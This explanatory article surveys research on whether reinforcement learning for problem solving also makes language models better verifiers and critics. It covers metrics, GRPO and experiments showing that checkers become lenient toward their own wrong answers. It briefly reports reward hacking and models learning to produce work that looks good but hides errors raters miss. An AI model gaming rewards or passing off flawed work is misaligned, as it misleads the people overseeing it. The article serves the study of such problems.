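# Critique and verification skills that language models gain from reinforcement learning

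## What counts as critique or verification, and when is it a byproduct of training?

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Such models now write software, mathematical proofs and research summaries, and developers increasingly use a second model, or a second pass by the same one, to check the results. Verification means deciding whether a piece of work is correct. Critique means identifying in writing what is wrong with the work and where. Both skills can improve through reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's attempts and updates the model to make the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Researchers disagree about whether rewarding a model only for solving problems also improves its ability to check work, or whether that ability must be trained directly.

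The question matters because people cannot check everything that models produce. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step, which took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run of 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or some 5.3 million attempts. People also miss errors in the work they do check. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (OpenAI, 2022) points out that people struggle to spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model that trains on human approval may learn to produce work that looks good but contains errors people systematically miss. Oversight may therefore have to rely on models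 as checkers. For cases where nobody has an answer key, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a correct answer as one against which a set of critic models can raise no valid objection within a fixed budget. Under that definition, an answer counts as correct if every critic misses its error, so it matters how good the critics are and how they acquired their skill.

### Verdict, localisation and critique

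Suppose a shop raises the price of a 200-euro coat by 10% and later cuts the new price by 10%. A model works out the final price in three steps: (1) 10% of 200 is 20, so the raised price is 220; (2) the cut is also 20; (3) the coat ends at 200. A checker could give a verdict that the answer is wrong. It could locate the error in step 2. Or it could write a critique explaining that step 2 takes 10% of the old price, but 10% of 220 is 22, so the coat ends at 198.

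A checker may do one of these and fail at the others. For example, a checker that redoes the sum, gets 198 and sees 200 on the page will reach the right verdict without reading the steps. A model can also reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, and a checker that looks only at the answer will pass the solution.

Pandit and colleagues compared how well models judge whole solutions with how well they locate the first wrong step. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89.7 in balanced accuracy (a measure explained below, on which 100 is perfect) on whole solutions, but 70.6 when it had to name the first wrong step. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20B fell from 83.9 to 46.1. Some of the drop occurs because a solution has many steps to choose from, while a verdict has only two possible values. The whole-solution score also gives a checker credit for calling a flawed solution wrong even if the step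 it objected to was sound.

A critique must also be usable by whoever receives it. OpenAI found that its models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at producing a concrete criticism a person could follow, and that the gap did not appear to shrink in larger models. In the same project, people who saw eight model-written critiques of a model-written summary found 50% more flaws than people who saw none. With deliberately misleading summaries, the critiques raised the share of people who spotted the planted flaw from 27% to 45%. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) instead measures usefulness by having a model revise its answer using the critique and having GPT-4 compare the revision with the original. The two measures may disagree, because a terse hint might be enough for a model to repair its answer but not for a person to understand the flaw.

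A correct verdict is weak evidence that a model checked anything. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) sorts the written reasoning of judge models by whether the judge did its own work, for instance by tracing a program's code, or only restated what another model had claimed. One judge, from the gpt-oss family, did its own work when it had no agreement between other models to rely on. When it could read opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it restated what another model had claimed, including in cases where its verdict was right.

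The solver is the model that produces the work. A verifier outputs a verdict or a score for correctness, a critic writes critiques, and a judge scores or compares outputs for quality, including when no single answer is correct. One model can fill several of these roles.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A checker can miss real errors, and it can raise false alarms. Take 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and a checker that produces these results:

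| | Flagged as wrong | Passed as correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound answers | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker catches, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its positive verdicts that are right. If "positive" means a flag, precision is 80 of 170, or 47%, so more than half of its flags are false. Balanced accuracy is the average of the checker's accuracy on wrong answers (80%) and on sound ones (90%), which is 85%.

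Plain accuracy would be 89%, which overstates how well the checker finds errors. A checker that passes everything without reading it scores 90% on the same set, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing. The weaker verifiers in *Hard2Verify* came close to this, marking nearly every step as correct. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If only 10 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the checker's error rates stayed the same, it would catch 8 wrong answers and wrongly flag 99 correct ones, and its precision would fall to about 7%.

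Papers differ on which verdict they call positive. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), a study of 37 models, counts "correct" as positive, which gives the checker in the table a precision of 810 out of 830, or 97.6%. The paper defines verifier gain as precision minus the solver's accuracy, which is 90% here. The difference of 7.6 points is the accuracy a user would gain by sampling new answers until the verifier accepts one, with no limit on attempts.

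All these figures depend on ground truth, meaning correctness labels obtained independently of the model doing the judging. These labels can be wrong. *ProcessBench* (2024), a benchmark for finding erroneous steps in mathematical solutions, warns that some of its human labels may be inaccurate, particularly on olympiad problems.

### How reinforcement learning scores a model

The older of the two main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model against people's ratings or rankings of outputs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, carried it out at OpenAI in three steps:

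1. People wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. People ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. The researchers fitted a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer.
3. The model produced new outputs, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the model towards higher scores.

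The last step rewards outputs based on predicted human preference, so an output that would fool the raters can score as well as one that deserves their approval.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the final step but replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, describes the procedure for school and competition mathematics. The model writes a solution, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one, and the solution earns a fixed reward if they match and zero otherwise. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from its starting point. For code, a program can run the solution against test cases. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) stress in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that the program may also reject a correct answer or accept an incorrect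 one. Current training uses both methods. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, human preferences are used mainly for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and RLVR for domains where a program can check the result.

Either method can lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its score without doing the task better. For this reason, Guo and colleagues did not use learned reward models in their reasoning training. They did use preference rewards in the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they found that longer use might lead to hacking.

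A score by itself does not tell the algorithm whether an attempt was good for that question. Older algorithms train an additional network to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper solution, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same question several times and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is the advantage:

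A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If the model makes eight attempts and two are right, the rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8) = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, with a cap on the size of the change. The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage in absolute value, so if six of the eight attempts had been right, each right attempt would have an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73.

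When all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, reports a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task. *VERPO* (2026) uses a variant of the formula that subtracts the mean but skips the division, which would give +0.75 and −0.25 in the example.

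The formula works with any source of reward, and in *DeepSeekMath* the scores came from a learned reward model. In this basic form, it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so checking isn't graded separately. If the model rechecks its arithmetic and the final answer is right, the rechecking gets the same +1.73 as the rest of the attempt, even if it was pointless.

### Three routes to a checking skill

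Under the first route, training rewards the model only for solving problems. The best-known case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues rewarded it only for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer and came to include verification and reflection, which the researchers describe as emerging without explicit teaching. If a model trained this way also becomes better at checking, that skill is a byproduct in the strict sense, because training never rewarded it directly. The reflective passages are remarks a solver makes about its own unfinished work, so separate measurements are needed to show whether the model also gives better verdicts on finished solutions.

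The second route rewards a model for correctly judging answers to problems with known solutions. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on solving with training on checking, using the same algorithm and groups of eight for both. In the solving version, the model receives a problem and is rewarded if its answer matches the reference. In the checking version, it also receives a candidate answer and is rewarded if its verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" matches the label. The researchers made half the candidate answers in each batch correct and half incorrect. Otherwise, a model could collect most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict. Training on checking can also produce generative verifiers, which give their verdict as text, usually after written reasoning.

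The third route rewards critiques that people rate highly, which amounts to RLHF with the critique as the output. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that criticises computer code, this way. The reward depends on what the raters noticed and believed, so a false alarm can receive as much reward as a report of a real bug if it persuades the rater.

When a verifier is trained on verdicts or a critic on ratings, checking is the training target, so the skill is not a byproduct. Such training may also transfer, meaning that it improves performance on a kind of task that was not in the training data. For example, a verifier trained on mathematics problems with known answers might also find gaps in proofs or mistakes in research papers. That would be valuable, since answer keys and reliable ratings are scarcest for the work that most needs checking. But people would still have to build a training set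 for checking in some domain first. If checking were a true byproduct, each improvement in solving would bring some improvement in checking without separate training for it.

It is usually hard to tell which part of a released model's training taught it to check answers. DeepSeek-R1, unlike R1-Zero, also went through rounds of imitation training and reinforcement learning against reward models for helpfulness and safety, so its checking skill could have come from any of these stages or from pretraining on internet text. Other critics fit none of the three routes, such as the ones OpenAI built in 2022, which used supervised learning on examples and no reinforcement learning. To show that checking skill is a byproduct of learning to solve problems, researchers have to train one model with rewards only for solving and compare its verdicts with ground truth before and after.

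## Why might learning to solve problems also teach a model to check them?

There are two main reasons to expect a model to learn checking as it learns to solve problems. Rewarding right answers may strengthen the checks the model makes while it reasons. A model that solves more problems can also check other answers to those problems by solving them itself.

### Checks inside the reasoning

RLVR can reinforce checking without grading it separately, because useful habits turn up more often in successful attempts. Suppose a model rechecks its arithmetic in half of its attempts at a problem, and succeeds in 40% of the attempts with a recheck and 20% of those without. Its overall success rate is 30%, with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.46. Under the GRPO formula, attempts with a recheck have an average advantage of (0.4 − 0.3) / 0.46, or about +0.22, and the others average −0.22. Training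 therefore makes rechecking more common.

Learning to solve problems reinforces only checks that improve answers. A recheck that always approves the answer has no average advantage, so training should not favour it. Not every model trained this way shows the habit of checking, either. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. According to the paper, both Qwen families were trained with GRPO, so GRPO alone does not explain the difference. The phrases are also a rough measure, since a model can write "let me check" without checking anything.

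### Checking by solving again

Suppose a checker solves the problem itself, accepts a candidate answer that matches its own and rejects any other. It solves the problem correctly with probability p. When its answer and the candidate answer are both wrong, they match with probability c. If the problem has only one right answer, the checker accepts right answers at rate p. It accepts a wrong answer only if it reaches the same one, which happens at rate (1 − p)c, so it rejects wrong answers at rate 1 − (1 − p)c.

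| p | c | Accepts right answers | Rejects wrong answers | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.835 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.945 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

With c fixed at 0.1, raising p from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 11 points of balanced accuracy. Almost all the gain comes from accepting more right answers, because the weaker solver already rejected nearly every wrong one.

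The last row shows the effect of matching mistakes, which are likely when a problem has a tempting wrong answer or few possible answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, c is about one third even if wrong choices are random. Training could raise c as well as p. If p rose from 0.7 to 0.8 while c rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the model would solve more problems but reject only 84% of wrong answers, down from 97%.

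The formulas assume that the checker's chance of solving a problem does not depend on whether the solver got it right, and that seeing the candidate answer does not influence the checker. In practice, models often fail on the same problems. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that solver and checker each get 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Both still solve 70% overall. With c at 0.8, the checker rejects only 65% of wrong answers instead of 76%, because most wrong answers come from hard problems.

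*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that models check in this way. The study used 15 models as both solvers and checkers on problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. Checkers accepted fewer right answers on harder problems, but their rejection of wrong answers showed no consistent trend. The formula gives a similar pattern when c is small. With c at 0.1, a fall in p from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts acceptance of right answers from 90% to 30%, but rejection of wrong answers only from 99% to 93%.

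The researchers also read the checkers' reasoning and found that the checkers tended to write their own solutions for comparison. They used GPT-4.1-mini to look for mistakes GPT-4o made when solving problems as part of its checks. On hard problems, GPT-4.1-mini found such mistakes in 39.1% of the cases where GPT-4o had rejected a right answer. Mistakes in re-solving therefore explain a large share of these wrong rejections, but not most of them.

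Other results fit the formula less well. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions written by the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. If Qwen2.5-72B were checking by re-solving, it would have to reach the same wrong answer as Qwen3-32B on 83% of the problems that Qwen3-32B got wrong. More likely, it read Qwen3-32B's solutions and accepted their reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong solutions from stronger solvers contained fewer contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing answers, which leaves fewer signs of error for a reader to notice.

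### Work with no answer to compare

A model can check an answer without an answer key by solving the problem again, but only if it can compare the two answers. Two valid proofs may share no steps, and two good research reports may share no sentences, so re-solving helps least with this kind of work, which has no answer key.

Comparing a candidate answer with one's own can fail even on puzzles with exact rules. A Sudoku grid may have several valid completions, so a checker that rejected every completion unlike its own would reject valid ones. The same is true of 3SAT, a puzzle in which the solver sets variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions. Yet Lu and colleagues found that these were among the tasks where verification helped most, which suggests that the models tested candidates against the rules. *Heimdall* (2025) studies a verifier for competition mathematics that checks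 solutions in two ways. It checks forwards whether each step is right, and backwards whether the conclusion fits the conditions in the problem. For example, to check backwards that x = 3 solves x³ + x = 30, it only needs to compute 27 + 3.

Finding a gap in an argument takes a different skill. Pandit and colleagues describe a case in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim in an olympiad solution but proved it for only one input. Another model, Seed-OSS-36B, accepted the step, but the human graders rejected it. Solving the problem again would not reveal this gap, because the claim could be true and still lack a proof. Training on final answers also does little to discourage such gaps, since a solution with an unjustified step earns the full reward if its final answer is right.

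### Is checking easier than producing?

Many researchers expect models to be useful checkers because checking an answer often takes less work than producing one. Filling in a Sudoku grid can require a long search, but confirming that a finished grid is valid only requires checking its 27 rows, columns and boxes. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, describes this contrast more generally with two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. A computer can solve any problem in P in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For problems in NP, it can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it, as *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) points out.

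The same paper shows that the advantage can disappear when a verifier must reject even valid steps if they don't lead towards a solution. If each problem has a single accepted line of reasoning and there are few possible next steps, such a verifier can also be used to solve problems, by trying every next step, keeping the one it approves, and repeating. An efficient method for verifying then gives an efficient method for generating, and vice versa.

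*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that checking an argument is easier than constructing one for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The paper represents reasoning as a network in which points are conclusions and arrows are valid inferences. To check an argument, a model looks up whether an arrow joins each conclusion to the next. It can do all the lookups at once, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers can check an argument of any length. To construct an argument, the model has to find a path from the premises to the goal. When some conclusions need several premises together, this is as hard as any problem in P, and researchers generally believe that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't do it.

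The proof assumes that the model can look up whether a step is valid, but determining this is often the hardest part of checking a real argument. It also concerns a single pass through the network, whereas reasoning models write out long intermediate work. And it shows what a transformer could compute, which may differ from what training teaches it.

An easy check helps only if the checker uses it. Checking a matrix product can take far less work than computing it again. To test whether A × B = C, a checker can multiply both sides by a random column of zeros and ones and compare the results. If C is wrong, each try exposes the error with a probability of at least one half. Lu and colleagues found smaller gains from verification on matrix multiplication, which they attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking the product. Since this shortcut exists, the results suggest that the models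 did not make good use of it.

Long arguments also reduce the advantage, because a checker has to be right about every step. If it has an independent 3% chance of wrongly flagging each sound step, it will pass a flawless 50-step argument only about 22% of the time (0.97⁵⁰). When Pandit and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 check their own olympiad solutions, the share of steps a model judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had solved correctly. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier, but this is a weak test, because a checker that marks every step as correct will match the solver's score.

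Their other results suggest that checking such solutions takes sustained reasoning. Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer raised its score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9. The scoring penalises a checker that is good only at passing sound steps or only at catching faulty ones. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the same model barely helped. Models that were better at solving hard problems also tended to be better checkers, so some solving ability may be necessary for checking at this level.

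When quality is a matter of taste, it is hard to tell how well a model checks work. A reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that language models can likewise prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. But we have no objective measure of quality to show whether such a preference is right.

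### Recognising and producing facts

A checker cannot work out an isolated fact, such as the result of a basketball game, from first principles, but it may still recognise one that it cannot produce. Davidson and colleagues tested this with 150 invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, so that no model could have seen them before. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on them, using supervised fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. They then tested whether each model could produce each fact, accept a correct statement of it and reject an incorrect one. None of the test questions appeared in the training data.

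In every model, verification improved before generation. At some stages of training, a model verified facts well above chance but produced almost none of them. The gap usually closed with more training, but never did in the smallest Phi-4 model. After further training on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

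In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the answer for each fact with a new one and trained the models on it. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one.

The researchers also tested commercial models on stock-market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. On average, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the facts and scored 73% in balanced accuracy when verifying them, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 65% and scored 83%. Guessing can account for the gaps between production and verification. A model that knew 45% of the facts and tossed a coin for the rest would score 72.5% on verification, and one that knew 65% would score 82.5%. The same calculation comes within about two points of the verification score for five of the six models tested. The exception is the smallest,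 GPT 5.4 nano, which did worse than a coin toss.

Some of the detailed results give better evidence of a gap between producing facts and verifying them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, so it would get 75% on verification if it recalled the score when it could and guessed otherwise. It accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. More reasoning effort did little to help GPT 5.4 produce facts, but made it more willing to accept statements, both true and false.

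Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found little benefit from verification on knowledge questions, and suggest that checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. The question format may explain some of the difference. Their knowledge tests were multiple-choice, so the solver only had to recognise the right answer among the options.

Other studies find that models can recognise correct answers that they cannot always produce. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes work by Gekhman and colleagues in which models ranked a correct answer above the alternatives but failed to produce it even after many attempts. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), fine-tuning cut a model's score on open trivia questions from 63.1 to 43.8, while its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. These findings concern facts, and a model may learn to check reasoning differently, but they show that training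 can change a model's ability to produce answers while leaving its ability to recognise them almost intact.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Training a model to solve problems may improve its checking or have no effect, or the model may already have learned to check during pretraining. Testing the model on the same finished solutions before and after training it only to solve problems can distinguish these possibilities. Some of the solutions should reach the right answer through a faulty step, because a model that checks only by solving the problem again and comparing answers will miss the error.

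| Explanation | Before training | On problems the model has newly learned to solve | On right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving practice improves re-solving | Checks only as well as its solving allows | Verdicts improve | Little change |
| Solving practice improves fault-finding | Misses many faulty steps | Verdicts improve | Catches more of the faults |
| Solving practice does not transfer | Any level | No change, or worse | No change, or worse |
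| The skill comes from pretraining | Checks well if prompted suitably | Little change | Little change |

The test before training needs care because a model may know how to check but fail to give its verdict in the required form. Lu and colleagues attribute the poor results of the Llama 3 base models, which have had no training after pretraining, to their unfamiliarity with the question-and-answer format. If reinforcement learning taught such a model the format, its score would improve even if its checking skill had not. Researchers can control for this by including a few worked examples of checking in the base model's prompt. If the examples raise its score as much as solving practice does, the practice has probably only brought out a skill the model already had.

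## Does training a model only to solve problems make it a better checker?

Two groups of researchers have tested nearly this question on small models. Training the models to solve problems made their verdicts on solutions better in some cases and worse in others, while models trained to give verdicts always scored higher. Released reasoning models check solutions better than ordinary models, but the two differ in too many other ways to conclude that training on problem solving is the cause.

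### Practice at solving against practice at judging

Chen and colleagues trained two copies each of three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They rewarded one copy of each model only for solving problems and the other only for judging its own solutions. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps on DAPO-Math-17K, a collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Each step used 128 prompts with eight attempts at each, so every copy made about a million scored attempts.

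All the models then judged solutions that another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had written for benchmark problems. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were right, where random guessing would average 50%.

| Model size | Before training | After practice at solving | After practice at judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
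| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving problems does not make a model correspondingly better at checking. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the 7B model gained 4.4 points from solving practice, nearly as much as the 5.0 points it gained from judging practice. The scores have no margins of error, so another training run might shrink or reverse both the 7B model's gain from solving practice and the 3B model's loss of 4.6 points.

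The 1.5B result is weaker evidence than it looks, because training on problems barely improved that model's solving. With majority voting over 32 attempts, its score rose only from 52.2 to 54.2 on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and from 22.4 to 23.4 on the harder OlympiadBench. Majority voting can hide progress in single attempts, but a model that learns little about solving gains little that could improve its checking. The 1.5B model also started below chance at checking, so some of its rise to 62.3 may come from learning to give a verdict in the required format.

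These were instruct models, which Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, partly with GRPO, so the "before" column may already include some benefit from reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore tests only whether further training on solving problems adds to any such benefit.

Another of the paper's tests covered checking during reasoning, where practice at solving problems ought to help most. GPT-4.1 rewrote the openings of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to include mistakes, and the models had to continue from there. The model that had practised judging recovered much more often than the untrained one, while the model that had practised solving recovered only slightly more often.

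Practice at judging, however, did carry over to solving. Averaged over six benchmarks, the copies trained to judge solved 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% of problems, from the smallest model to the largest, compared with 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9% for the copies trained to solve. The 7B judge also used about a quarter as many tokens per problem as the 7B solver (1,152 against 4,458). Chen and colleagues think it had learned when a check was needed and so used fewer words on pointless ones. Alternating between the two kinds of practice raised the 7B average to 40.3%.

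Training a model to judge answers helps it solve problems more than training it to solve problems helps it judge, possibly because a model can judge an answer by solving the problem itself. A model that does this earns its reward only if it solves the problem correctly, so it gets some practice at solving while learning to judge. Training only on solving gives it no practice at reading a finished solution and deciding whether it is correct.

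### Models that approve their own answers

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, ran a similar experiment from a cleaner starting point, using Qwen2.5 base models rather than instruct models. They trained one copy of each model only to solve problems, using about 8,500 competition problems, and another both to solve problems and to judge its own solutions. In the table, the first number is the percentage of problems the model solved and the second is the percentage of its own solutions that it judged correctly, averaged over five benchmarks.

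| Model size | Before training | Solving only | Solving and judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 1.1 / 20.2 | 24.0 / 26.8 | 24.4 / 74.5 |
| 3 billion | 14.1 / 25.3 | 32.5 / 35.8 | 33.5 / 74.3 |
| 7 billion | 17.5 / 50.5 | 41.7 / 46.6 | 42.9 / 69.2 |

Here solving practice clearly taught the models to solve. Judging by the second numbers, it also seems to have improved checking in the smaller models and harmed it in the largest. But each model judged its own solutions, so the solutions being checked changed along with the checker. A checker that approves everything gets the same score as the solver. As checkers, the models trained only to solve scored just 3 to 5 points above that level, so they seem to have approved nearly everything they wrote.

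The untrained 7B model, by contrast, solved 17.5% of the problems but gave the right verdict on 50.5% of its solutions, so it must have recognised at least 40% of its failures. Some of those may have been easy to spot, because the scoring distinguished wrong answers from answers the model had failed to put in the required box, and untrained models often make such formatting mistakes.

The high scores in the last column should be read with the same caution. The 1.5B model solved 24.4% of the problems, so it could have scored about 76% by marking all its solutions as wrong, slightly more than the 74.5% it achieved. MATH500 gives better evidence that the model had learned something, because it solved about half of those problems. Its verdicts on those solutions were right 75.9% of the time, 21 points more than it would have scored by marking them all as right.

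Liu and colleagues give an example in which a model trained only to solve problems checks its answer but misses the error. They asked for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The solving-only 7B model answered 222 and, in its verification step, confirmed only that 222 is divisible by 2 and by 3. A multiple of 30 must also be divisible by 5. The model trained in judging answered 2220 and checked that it ends in 0 and that its digits add up to a multiple of 3. This is a single selected example, but it is consistent with the scores.

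### Why rewards for solving can make a checker lenient

In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied how a model's checking changes as it practices solving problems. They taught multiplication and Sudoku to transformers with 1, 4 and 16 million parameters, small enough to train from scratch dozens of times. Each model proposes a step, judges whether it is correct, and tries again if it judges the step wrong. The models first learned to judge steps from labelled examples. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then rewarded only correct final answers, so any change in their judgments during this stage was a byproduct.

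The study measures the false acceptance rate, e₊, which is the share of wrong steps that the model accepts, and the false rejection rate, e₋, which is the share of correct steps that it rejects. The two rates add up to 100% for a model that gives verdicts at random. Yu and colleagues prove that, for a simplified task with unlimited attempts, checking raises accuracy whenever the sum is below 100%, so even a weak checker can help.

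The next table shows the effect of reinforcement learning on hard multiplication problems, where the larger number had six to eight digits. Some models gave one verdict on the whole step, and others gave one on each part. Balanced accuracy is calculated from the two error rates, and all figures are percentages.

| Model and type of check | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected | Balanced accuracy | Problems solved |
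|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million, whole step | 2.4 → 55.5 | 23.6 → 1.8 | 87 → 71 | 62.2 → 77.0 |
| 4 million, each part | 3.3 → 24.2 | 25.1 → 5.0 | 86 → 85 | 47.6 → 64.3 |
| 16 million, whole step | 1.4 → 9.3 | 13.9 → 1.1 | 92 → 95 | 76.7 → 81.1 |
| 16 million, each part | 2.5 → 25.2 | 7.0 → 3.1 | 95 → 86 | 76.4 → 77.8 |

After reinforcement learning, every model solved more problems but also accepted more wrong steps. The 4-million-parameter model with whole-step checks caught almost 98% of its wrong steps before reinforcement learning and fewer than half afterwards. The 16-million-parameter model with whole-step checks also caught fewer errors, but its balanced accuracy rose. Across the whole study, false rejections fell by more than five points in 25 cases, and false acceptances rose in 20 of those.

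Yu and colleagues explain the shift by what each error costs. A false rejection makes the model repeat work, and it can run out of attempts before it reaches an answer. If the model proposes a right step with probability μ, the average number of attempts it needs for each accepted step is

1 / [(1 − μ)e₊ + μ(1 − e₋)]

The expression in brackets is the probability that the model accepts its own proposal. For the 4-million-parameter model with whole-step checks, μ rose from 77.6% to 89.9% during training. Together with the new error rates, this increase cuts the average number of attempts from about 1.67 to 1.07. As proposals improve, the model also has fewer wrong steps to accept, so leniency does less damage. Leniency is also easy to learn, since it may take only a small shift in the network's last layer.

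A further experiment tested this explanation. The researchers let the 4-million-parameter model choose whether to check each multiplication step, but replaced its verdicts with those of an expert program with deliberately added errors. With false acceptances fixed at 10%, the model came to check 59.8% of its steps when false rejections were also at 10%, but stopped checking altogether when they were at 40%. Rewarding correct answers therefore encouraged checking only when the checks rarely rejected correct steps.

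The rise in false acceptances may overstate the harm. Each model judged its own steps and made many fewer wrong ones after reinforcement learning. The wrong steps that remained may have been harder to spot. On easy multiplication, with numbers of up to five digits, the 4-million-parameter model with whole-step checks reduced its false acceptances from 25.1% to 22.6% and its false rejections from 5.9% to 1.1%.

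The study also supports Chen and colleagues' finding that learning to check can improve solving, although here the models learned to check through supervised training. Training the smallest model to judge whole steps raised its score on hard multiplication from 2.0% to 52.7%, even when it didn't check its work while solving. The largest model gained nothing from the same training.

Full-sized models also become more lenient after post-training. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training and found that the post-trained versions rejected fewer of their own correct answers but accepted more of their own wrong ones.

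### Released reasoning models

Solving practice looks more helpful in comparisons of released models. In late 2024, developers began to release reasoning models, trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before answering. *ProcessBench* tested some of the earliest ones. It contains 3,400 solutions, and a checker must name the first wrong step in each or say that there is none. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions (a) and on sound ones (b), 2ab / (a + b), so it is high only if both are high.

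OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored 87.9, while its ordinary model GPT-4o scored 61.9. The gap was similar between two Alibaba models with 32 billion parameters. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, scored 71.5, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 49.3.

*JudgeBench* (2024) found a similar difference when models had to choose the better of two responses. Each of its 350 items pairs a right and a wrong response to the same question in mathematics, coding, reasoning or general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote both responses, so their style offers few clues to which is right. The judge sees each pair twice, once in each order, and fails the item if its two verdicts conflict. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, compared with 73.1% for DeepSeek-R1, 75.4% for OpenAI's o1-preview and 80.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini, the best result.

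Developers have since replaced all of these models. GPT-5's high score on whole solutions in *Hard2Verify* is more recent, but it is on a different scale and does not show which part of GPT-5's training produced it.

The older comparisons have the same problem. Reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in size, training data and how much they write before answering, and *JudgeBench* shows that several such differences matter a good deal on their own.

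| What changes | Comparison on *JudgeBench* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of reasoning | o3-mini at low and high effort | 70.6 → 80.9 |
| Size | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters | 40.9 → 56.9 |
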